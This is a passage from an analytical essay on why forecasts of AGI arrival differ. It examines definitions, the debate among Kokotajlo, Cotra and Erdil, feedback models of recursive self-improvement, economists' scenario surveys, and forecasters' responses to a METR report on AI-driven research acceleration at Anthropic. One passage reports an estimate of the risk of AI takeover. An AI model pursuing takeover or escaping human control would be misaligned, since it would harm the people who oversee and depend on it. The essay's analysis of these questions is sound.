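The bar can also rise unintentionally. If AI helps people do their jobs better each year, a machine that has to beat them faces a harder test each year. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this by comparing AI with professionals' performance in 2025, and the 2019 survey by comparing it with workers in 2019. The HLMI definition doesn't specify a year.

Researchers may have become stricter about what counts as success. In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016. Researchers in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of them, even though forecasts for HLMI had moved earlier. Progress may have been slower than researchers expected, or they may have started to demand more before saying that AI could do these tasks. But people with short timelines change their standards too. In 2022, Cotra moved her forecast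 to earlier dates partly because she had lowered her bar for "transformative".

### The prediction "AGI 2027"

*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an annual review that grades its past predictions, makes nine new ones. Eight describe an event, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents. The full text of the ninth is "AGI 2027," which does not specify what would count as AGI.

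Lee rates how easily an outsider could grade each prediction from public information. Four are easy, two are moderately hard and two are hard, mostly because companies measure results differently or might keep an incident secret. Lee considers only "AGI 2027" impossible to grade. A year from now some people will say that AGI has arrived and others will say that it is far off, and neither group will be able to prove the other wrong.

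The deadline is vague as well. The State of AI Report will grade its predictions in 2027, so if it keeps to its usual autumn date, AGI could still arrive between the grading and the end of the year. The prediction also has no probability, so nobody can use it to test calibration.

One of the previous year's predictions shows the value of a threshold. The prediction was that a major retailer would report more than 5% of online sales from purchases by AI agents, and that advertising spending on agents would reach $5 billion. Agents started to buy things, but both figures fell short, so the report counted the prediction as a miss. Lee argues that the miss was informative because it showed that the change had begun but was still small.

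Lee also defends "AGI 2027" by arguing that it may be closer to a declaration for the report's tenth anniversary than to a measurement, and that leaving AGI undefined may be more honest than choosing a definition that settles the answer in advance. But a forecaster who can't choose between definitions could give a date for each, so that readers could see how much the date depends on the definition.

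### What remains under one definition

LEAP's AGI question gives everyone the same detailed definition, and the median forecasts of experts and superforecasters were only three years apart. But people within each group can disagree even when the groups' medians are close, and a shared definition doesn't guarantee agreement on dates. METR's time horizon leaves little room for interpretation, yet the groups' median forecasts for when it would reach 8 hours ranged from 2028 to 2037.

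AI researchers seem to underestimate how much they differ. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 44% of respondents asked about their disagreement with the typical AI researcher over when HLMI would arrive said "not much", and only 10% said "a lot". Yet among those asked for a year, about 15% thought HLMI would reach a 50% chance of arriving within 7 years, and about 15% thought that would take 50 years or more.

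The gap between LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project is even harder to attribute to definitions. The project's TED-AI has to beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while LEAP's AGI only has to beat 90% of professionals at most of their non-physical tasks. Yet the project's forecasters gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no major deliberate slowdown, while the median LEAP expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance of LEAP's AGI by 2039. The two groups would probably have been even further apart if they had forecast the same level of ability.

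LEAP's question is stricter in other ways, because the AI must also be on sale at a limited cost and most of the panel must recognise it as AGI. A company's best system might not qualify if the company kept it private or if it was extremely expensive to run. But these conditions would explain most of the gap only if AI that outperforms the world's best experts stayed secret, unaffordable or unrecognised for about a decade.

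## Which beliefs about the world keep the forecasts apart?

In 2023 three forecasters estimated when AI would be able to replace people in 99% of the jobs that are now fully remote. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, Cotra 13 years and Erdil 40. They were using the same definition, and each had already spent hundreds of hours on the subject. *AI Timelines*, published by Habryka, records the three-hour written discussion in which they tried to find out why their estimates differed.

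Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from a model based on computing power, like the one in Cotra's 2020 report, that treats better algorithms as reducing the computing power needed. Erdil gave a 50% chance that this kind of model captures all or most of what matters. If it does, he would roughly agree with Cotra. Otherwise, he saw no clear path to AGI, so he expected the long wait typical of technologies that seem possible but that nobody has a concrete plan to build.

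Erdil gave a one-third chance to a wait of more than 75 years. If the computing model makes such a long wait very unlikely, he must have thought it about two-thirds likely assuming the model is wrong. His median of 40 years therefore combined two very different forecasts, and evidence for or against the model could move it a long way.

Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed more about how much weight to give the arguments than about which ones were good. Cotra gave Kokotajlo's scenario a 25% probability, about half his estimate, and remarked that such a small difference is hard to argue about. A single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would move someone from 25% to 50%.

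Four cruxes come up repeatedly in this discussion and in later ones.

### Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

Cotra had been surprised by how slowly companies turned language models into products. The products she had expected in 2021 arrived in 2023. She thought one reason was that models were poor at learning new things from a few examples. GPT-3 seemed to learn translation from a couple of sample sentences, but it had already learned both languages and only had to identify the task. Humans evolved to hunt on the savannah, yet the same kind of brain can run a company, and models had nothing like that ability to generalise.

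Erdil pointed to reports that GPT-4 could not play tic-tac-toe. He expected later systems to have similarly odd gaps in ability, which would cause problems whenever someone tried to use them in place of a person.

Kokotajlo agreed that products had arrived more slowly than he expected. But he thought much of the delay came from making AI useful to ordinary customers, which an AI company can skip when it uses its own models. In his view, an AI that could do a remote engineer's job could also do much of the work of fitting itself into the company. It wouldn't have to be free of errors, as long as large groups of AI agents could notice their mistakes and recover.

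The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects for a different reason. He argues that if people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it as a task, they can hand it to AI. Humans are left with the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but essential. Benchmarks consist of specified tasks, so by this argument AI could pass all of them and people would still be the bottleneck.

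In 2023 Erdil forecast that AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years. By the autumn of 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in an essay that Smith (2026) quotes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected such a result to take 27 years. Kokotajlo was much more accurate about how hard a problem AI could solve.

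The evidence on whole jobs is more mixed. OpenAI said in September that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed only 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs and 25% of those involving writing code to serve models.

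Narayanan says that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, which release software somewhat faster but still need engineers. It is unclear whether users are better off. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees with sceptics, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive.

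This combination is consistent with both views. In November 2025, *AI 2027* published a joint statement with Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change society over decades. Both sides expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks soon but thought it might still regularly fail at mundane tasks. Another saturated benchmark is therefore about as likely under one view as under the other, so it gives little evidence about which is right.

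Erdil agreed to a more useful test, in which an AI trained on platform games and visual novels tries a first-person shooter for the first time. If he had seen such an AI get decent at the shooter in 2025 after the equivalent of an hour's play, he would have moved substantially towards Kokotajlo's view. The test bears directly on the crux because it measures how well AI learns something unfamiliar.

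### How much can AI speed up its own development?

METR (2026) points out that people mean different things by "recursive self-improvement." Some use the term for any feedback in which AI helps develop better AI, which has already begun, while others reserve it for much stronger feedback. AI timelines depend on how strong this feedback is.

Kokotajlo thought in 2023 that OpenAI's research could go about ten times as fast with AI engineers who worked at ten times human speed. He attributed roughly half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. If algorithms improved ten times as fast and computing power grew as before, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast. Erdil thought algorithms contributed less than computing power, but even if their share were a third, progress would still be four times as fast.

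The exact share of progress that comes from algorithms matters less than whether ten times as much engineering produces ten times as much algorithmic progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If a shortage of computing power let algorithms improve only twice as fast, overall progress would be just 1.5 times as fast, even by Kokotajlo's split. Cotra expected the tenfold gain to come eventually, but only after companies had reorganised their work around the first AI engineers.

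Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that automating AI research could have a large effect. Soon after AI can do AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Software can also improve without new factories. Diminishing returns are the main force slowing this progress, since researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first.

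A simple model shows why modest disagreements about these forces lead to very different forecasts. Suppose that every improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement *k* times as large, which produces another, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is:

$$1+k+k^2+k^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-k}$$

Feedback doubles the original improvement if *k* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total improvement grows without limit.

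The technology writer Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simple model, this puts *k* between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback adds only 11% to 25%. Smith summarises Naam's reasons:

- AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
- Each increase in AI's ability speeds up research by less than the one before.
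- Accelerating progress takes exponentially more money and computing power.
- AI progress had not yet sped up.

Naam still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and admits he could be the next forecaster to underestimate it. His figure describes the loop as it was in 2026, and the loop could get stronger. OpenAI's success rate on tasks that take two to four hours doubled to 46% in seven months. But that rate can only double once more, so most of a fivefold or tenfold increase would have to come from longer and harder tasks.

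Patel argues that AI research is like mathematics, where AI improved very quickly once it could practise on thousands of problems with checkable answers. Data is then less of a constraint, because AI can generate its own practice. This may not hold for work that is hard to check, such as managing people. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) notes that AI companies now concentrate on coding and AI research, and doubts that automating them would soon lead to superintelligence in every field. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) also thinks that self-improvement is real but won't cause a sudden takeoff.

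The time each round takes matters too. If the first round of improvement took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds would fit into 24 months. But if no round could take less than 3 months, perhaps because training a model takes that long, there would be only four rounds a year once rounds had shrunk to 3 months. Ord proves more generally in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can't reach infinity at a fixed date unless the time per round rapidly approaches zero, though it can still be faster than exponential.

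Computing power also helps explain the gap between Cotra and Kokotajlo. In 2023 companies could train much larger models just by spending more on chips that were already available. Cotra expected this to get harder within three or four years, when further growth would require new data centres and chip factories. She gave a 25% chance of automating remote work before then, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

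When growth in computing power slows, a moderate technical disagreement can become a gap of a decade between forecasts. Suppose the computing power used to train the largest model grows fourfold a year for four years from 2023, and by 50% a year after that. If AGI needs 100 times as much as was used in 2023, it arrives after 3.3 years. If it needs 10,000 times as much, it arrives after 13 years, rather than the 6.6 it would take if fourfold growth continued. These growth rates are invented, but the two waits are close to Kokotajlo's and Cotra's medians, and Kokotajlo thought AGI would need a few orders of magnitude less computing power than Cotra did.

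In 2023 Kokotajlo expected coding assistants to make engineers slightly faster at first. Later, every researcher would have a team of fast virtual engineers that sometimes made stupid mistakes. Finally, something like a million AI agents would do the research while humans watched. OpenAI's reports from late 2026 resemble the second of these stages. Erdil had expected AI engineers to benefit more than most workers, but he did not expect AI to be able to do everything they do, even by 2033.

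The last of Naam's four reasons has held up worst. By November, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming, had found that AI progress had accelerated, though each unit of progress cost more than before. METR guessed that AI caused most of an acceleration at Anthropic.

Even so, faster progress is compatible with both views. If *k* is 0.2, feedback makes progress 25% faster, and it then stays at that speed. If *k* is above 1, progress should keep accelerating even when a company stops adding computing power and staff. The leading companies keep adding computing power, so outsiders can't easily tell whether faster progress comes from strong feedback or from greater spending.

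### How quickly do institutions adopt AI?

Erdil expected a delay even if someone could make perfect digital copies of a productive human, because people would not start using the copies immediately. His median for the delay was a few years, but he thought it might last a decade. Kokotajlo expected AI companies to use AI engineers long before the rest of the economy did. If he is right, AGI could be close while most businesses have hardly changed.

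This crux directly affects the forecast date of any milestone that requires AI to be in use, such as a large effect on jobs. It also determines whether forecasters treat little economic change as evidence that AGI is far away, as David did but Clara did not in the earlier example.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separate disagreement about what AI will be able to do from disagreement about the economic consequences. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at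 most cognitive and physical tasks.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Their median forecast for US growth from 2025 to 2029 was 2.5% a year, or 3.3% if AI progress was rapid. For the late 2040s, they forecast 3.5% in the rapid scenario, while AI experts forecast 5.3%. The economists most often explained these modest effects by saying that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably.

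Karger and colleagues then split the variance of the economists' pooled forecasts into four parts.

| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
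| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreements about AI ability and about its economic effects together account for 16.4% of the variance in growth forecasts. About 98% of that share comes from disagreement about what happens to the economy at a given level of AI ability. The economist Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

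The economists disagree about how fast AI will progress, and the middle half of them gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. Their disagreement barely affects their growth forecasts, because they expect AI's abilities to make little difference to growth by 2030. Respondents to the LEAP survey in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability than these economists did, yet made much the same economic forecasts.

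The 16.1% also includes disagreements that have little to do with AI, such as how trade wars and an ageing population will affect growth. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it leaves out disagreement about which of the two will happen. A rough estimate from the economists' quartiles suggests correcting this would raise the share for disagreement about AI progress from 0.3% to about 2%, still far below the share for economic effects. Karger and colleagues add that two people who chose the same scenario may have pictured somewhat different AI abilities, though the written explanations suggest this was not a large problem.

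These forecasts also imply that ordinary economic growth is only weak evidence against rapid AI progress. If both sets of forecasts roughly follow bell curves, growth of 2.5% a year up to 2029 is about 0.6 times as likely with rapid progress as without it. An economist who initially gave rapid progress a 14% probability would lower it only to about 9% after seeing that growth. The likelihood ratio of 0.6 is much closer to Clara's 0.78 than to David's 0.22, so the economists' forecasts give little support to David's view that weak GDP effects are strong evidence of long timelines.

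The economic evidence by early 2026 was also ambiguous. Karger and colleagues cite a US study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found similar falls but no strong link to whether the employer had adopted AI. US economic growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years. Someone who believes adoption is slow would expect this, but so would Kokotajlo for a period when AI companies are the main users of their best tools.

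### Is history a fair guide to AI?

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams describes views common among people who work on AI safety. One is that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after arriving, even though electricity and the internet took decades to do so. The economists in Karger's survey used similar precedents to reach the opposite conclusion.

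The case for relying on precedent is that powerful technologies have repeatedly needed new infrastructure, skills and rules before they changed the economy. The objection is that people had to do all of that work, whereas AI that could redesign a workplace or train its own replacement might remove some of the delays that held back electricity. Kokotajlo has argued similarly that AI could automate much of the work of adopting it.

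Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the split to beliefs about history. They argue that the two camps, which they call "transformationalists" and "skeptics", disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and what path technological progress follows. They consider these disagreements more philosophical than technical.

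The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but he believes that a faster-improving one then replaces it, so technology as a whole keeps improving exponentially. The historian Henry Adams reasoned similarly in the early 1900s. He extrapolated from the rate at which coal production doubled, and predicted that by 2025 at the latest progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues more cautiously that superintelligence is likely if current trends continue and if it is technically possible, but that neither condition is certain.

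Fisher and Severini's account fits Erdil quite well. He was sceptical of any argument with a wild conclusion, such as a thousandfold increase in humanity's energy use within 10 or 20 years, because people can tell compelling stories for and against it. Kokotajlo thought this scepticism was a poor guide compared with building models and debating them. But the account doesn't explain why Kokotajlo and Cotra, who share most assumptions about history, gave forecasts nine years apart. It also understates how much technical evidence matters, since the video game test could have changed Erdil's mind without changing his view of history.

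People can also read the same historical record differently. According to Erdil's second-hand account, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain by around 2010. Cotra thought Moravec was looking very good because his theory, that AI would get interesting once computers were powerful enough, had proved right. Erdil focused on the date, replying that if AGI arrived in 2037, the wait would have been about twice as long as Moravec predicted.

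They disagreed about delays in a similar way. Hofstadter's law holds that things always take longer than expected, even when people allow for the law. Erdil thought Kokotajlo's forecast left too little room for it. Kokotajlo replied that the law applies to plans, where people imagine a series of steps and forget what could go wrong, but not to trends, since nobody halves the slope of a graph of computer speed to allow for surprises. He had already doubled the wait in his fastest scenario, moving it from 2025 to 2027, and was willing to add a few more years, but not 15.

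By late 2026, Kokotajlo had lost part of this argument, since his median had moved later than 2027. Erdil's median had moved earlier by a much larger amount, to 2045.

The larger question about precedent is harder to test. In a 2025 joint statement, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. Both sides therefore expected the economy to look ordinary in 2026, and they may not find out whose reading of history was right until AI can already do most people's jobs.

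## What happened when one report reached everyone in November 2026?

On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Over the next three weeks, several well-known forecasters responded in public, and some gave new dates. Forecasters rarely all get the same major piece of evidence in the same week, so their responses make it easier to see why people disagree about what evidence means.

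### What METR measured

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators at Anthropic for eleven weeks from mid-August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

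The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old pace, Anthropic's most recent year of progress would have taken about two years.

METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later growth look too fast, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks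 than other companies' models.

METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

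METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and that the missing evidence was important, but they can't check the reasoning.

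Clara and David were in a similar position when they exchanged probabilities without sharing their evidence. Aumann's theorem suggests that outsiders should treat METR's conclusion as evidence in its own right. But METR's staff write that much of the redacted material could plausibly be read in several ways, and that they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it. Publishing everything might have let outsiders argue in more detail without bringing them to agree.

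Unequal access to private evidence had probably kept people's timelines from converging before November too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic released Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Data on unreleased models rule out that view. An outsider and an Anthropic employee could each have extrapolated from the best trend they had and reached different dates without either making a mistake.

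Some readers also had reason to doubt Anthropic, which controlled the evidence. invertedpassion (2026) notes in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that the company was about to sell shares to the public and would benefit from appearing to accelerate. But Anthropic also had a reason to report a low figure, because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" at about twice the fastest earlier rate.

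Anthropic's August risk report can be partly checked, because METR read both the public and private versions. In public, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2 times, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. In this case, Anthropic's public wording made the acceleration seem smaller than its private wording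 did, although the share sale would lead a suspicious reader to expect the opposite.

The evidence is likely to stay private for now. On November 27 the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated December 4, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

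### The forecasters who moved a long way

The AI Futures Project responded within five days. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had hurried because the topic was urgent, and that they might have made modelling errors. From METR's two estimates, they inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given a chance of under 4% for such a large speed-up by November.

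In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. SAR is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone. Now he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. METR's report influenced the group more than anything else did.

The forecasters used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive. Extending the recent pace of improvement in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending staff's own estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. The forecasters also kept only the runs of their existing model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, which gave a median SAR date of February 2027. The median was later when they also required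 the speed-up to be only 1.2-fold in May. The methods largely agree, but several depend on data from one company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

Keeping only the runs that match updates the forecast within the model, but an event that was very unlikely under the model is also evidence against the model itself. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in the model and put the other 20% on a rival view under which this speed-up had a 40% chance. If the speed-up is real, the forecaster's confidence in the model should fall to 29%. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

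Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, responded even sooner. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. In March she had given fully automated AI research only a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, according to her Planned Obsolescence post.

Cotra argued that AI must be helping researchers much more than a doubling of progress suggests. Researchers speed up only the algorithms. If algorithms account for half of progress, as in Kokotajlo's 2023 estimate, they have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allowed for a range of two to three times.

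In a simple model, labour and experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms, and the company has no extra computing power for experiments. AI then has to multiply researchers' labour by four to double the rate of discovery, and by nine to triple it. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra raised the estimate to about ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had put the figure at about 12.

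Greenblatt had already written, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that a fourfold speed-up would "radically shorten" his timelines, though he thought it very unlikely. He meant that AI would be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed. By Mowshowitz's account, Greenblatt had expected overall progress to speed up by only 15% to 30% in 2026. If Cotra's tenfold estimate is right, the speed-up is more than twice as large as the one Greenblatt described.

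Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind was larger, but the METR report came near the end of it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. By November 13 he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible. He had been changing his mind for three months, largely because of AI's gains in subjects like mathematics, and he cites METR as support for a conclusion he was already approaching.

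Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, spoke as a private citizen in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that time at closer to 10% than 1%. He said that "some hypothetical risk at some point in the future" had become a severe risk in the next 6 to 12 months. This shows which way his view changed, but not by how much.

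Some people then updated on each other's views. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already begun to shorten his timelines because of recent events, and the Christiano interview led him to shorten them further. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) gives Christiano's words considerable weight because of Christiano's standing and experience. That is reasonable, but Christiano may have been reacting partly to METR's report. Readers who have already updated on the report should therefore give his opinion less weight than they otherwise would, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

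### The case for moving less

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but by November 22 he had become uncomfortable with that position. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people were updating too quickly, though he accepts the acceleration as real in his main objection. METR measured progress towards automating AI research. Many people with long timelines think the harder part comes afterwards, because automated researchers would still lack data from fields outside AI. The report doesn't cover that step, so it gives these people no reason to change their minds about it.

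Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR had ruled out training compute as the main explanation, but not compute for experiments. If experiment compute was at twice its trend level, a model by Greenblatt implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped researchers no more than before. It would be odd for Anthropic not to buy more experiment compute, since researchers who work faster can make use of more experiments.

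He then questions the staff polls, in which employees used emoji on Slack to report how much AI sped up their work. In his own explainer, he had assumed a sevenfold speed-up. He then calculated that this implies Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than its best AI models. He suspects that the researchers would reject both statements.

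OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to have the newest AI rather than GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies the AI speeds up each researcher by a factor of only about 1.3, and overall progress by 1.10 to 1.12. He expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. The survey also covers a different company and leaves out any help researchers were already getting from GPT-5.2.

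Multiplying Tadepalli's two effects together, a rough way to combine them, gives progress about 1.4 times as fast as before. This matches METR's figure for all developers' models and falls within the range METR would not find surprising, but it is well below METR's central estimate of 2. Tadepalli's account therefore works best if the acceleration was smaller than METR estimated.

He also cites Google DeepMind's progress as evidence. He had stopped counting it as a leading lab because he believed its rivals' better internal models would keep them ahead, but its newest Gemini models then did extremely well on benchmarks. If AI assistance now determined which company led, it would be harder to explain how one with weaker internal models had caught up.

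Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". One way to test this is to apply the rule that future probabilities should average out to the present one. Anyone whose dates moved earlier when METR reported a doubling should have been prepared to move them later if METR had reported a speed-up of 1.1. Few people write down in advance how they would respond to each result, so it is hard to know how many would have passed the test.

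Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the report was right but not very informative. On November 9 he said he had made only minor updates because he had "already made major ones". He was more surprised that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, since six weeks earlier Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5x. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he describes many of the new forecasts as "people fixing their failure to update previously". Readers could check how much he had already updated only by looking at dated forecasts he made before the report.

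Yet Mowshowitz's forecast is a little later than the AI Futures Project's. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. So someone can believe that others were slow to update and that some have now gone too far.

Nathan Lambert had already given a different reason for caution in September, when he argued in *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) that the competitive culture around the San Francisco labs amplifies any concern about AI. He recalled that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on schedule. If a much weaker report would have alarmed the same people, their alarm in November is little evidence of this one's strength, but that doesn't mean METR's measurements are wrong.

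### Why the same number moved people differently

Part of the difference comes from what people expected. The table shows the probability each of three readers should assign to AI speeding up progress by about 1.7 times rather than hardly at all. A wary reader considers METR's result 3 times as likely with the large speed-up as with almost none, and a trusting reader considers it 10 times as likely.

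| Before the report | After, if wary of it | After, if trusting it |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 11% | 29% |
| 20% | 43% | 71% |
| 80% | 92% | 98% |

A reader who already thought a large speed-up 80% likely could not raise that estimate much, which is roughly how Mowshowitz describes his own position. Starting from 4%, a reader would need to consider METR's result more than 24 times as likely with a large speed-up as without one before concluding that the speed-up was probably real. The AI Futures Project's forecasters therefore either trusted METR a great deal or had never fully believed their own model's 4%.

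People who believed Anthropic's statements about its own progress already had much of the information in METR's report, so it should not have changed their views much. It should have had more effect on people who had dismissed those statements as marketing but trusted METR. People who distrusted both had little reason to change their views.

But two readers can agree on everything METR measured and still move further apart about superintelligence. Suppose Clara and David both read the report and raise their probability of SAR in 2027 from 20% to 60%. If SAR does arrive that year, Clara thinks TED-AI has an 80% chance of following before the year ends, while David thinks the chance is 20%. Assuming TED-AI can't come without SAR, Clara's forecast for TED-AI in 2027 rises from 16% to 48% and David's from 4% to 12%. Both forecasts triple, so the gap between them grows from 12 percentage points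 to 36.

This resembles the real disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. They discussed it three weeks after the report came out, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil said they differed mainly on how likely they thought a "software-only singularity" was, in which AI improves itself many times over with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. He gave this a 10–20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not.

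Patel has offered some evidence on this step. He and a Princeton student compared the data and model designs used for pretraining between 2019 and 2026, and found that better data explained more of the improvement than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter and artificially generate it. Machine learning researchers can do this without expertise in other fields, so perhaps automated ones could too. But the study covers only pretraining and doesn't show that the same methods would work for jobs where success is hard to define.

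METR's estimate also does not rule out Naam's view that the feedback loop is weak. In the simple model from the previous section, where each improvement leads to another *k* times as large, a 1.7-fold speed-up corresponds to a *k* of about 0.4, at least twice what Naam's September estimate implied. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast and AI causes 80% of that, *k* is about 0.2, the top of Naam's range. If progress is three times as fast, *k* is nearly 0.6. None of these values is high enough for the loop to sustain itself, so the disagreement is about whether *k* will keep rising, which METR's estimate for a single year can't settle.

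### Did the spread narrow?

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | SAR: 50% before 2029 | SAR: slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Patel | Superintelligence: most of a decade away or more | Superintelligence: by 2030 |
| Christiano | A hypothetical future risk | Superintelligence: one in three within a year |
| Mowshowitz | Says he had already made major updates | SAR: a little under 50% in 2027 |
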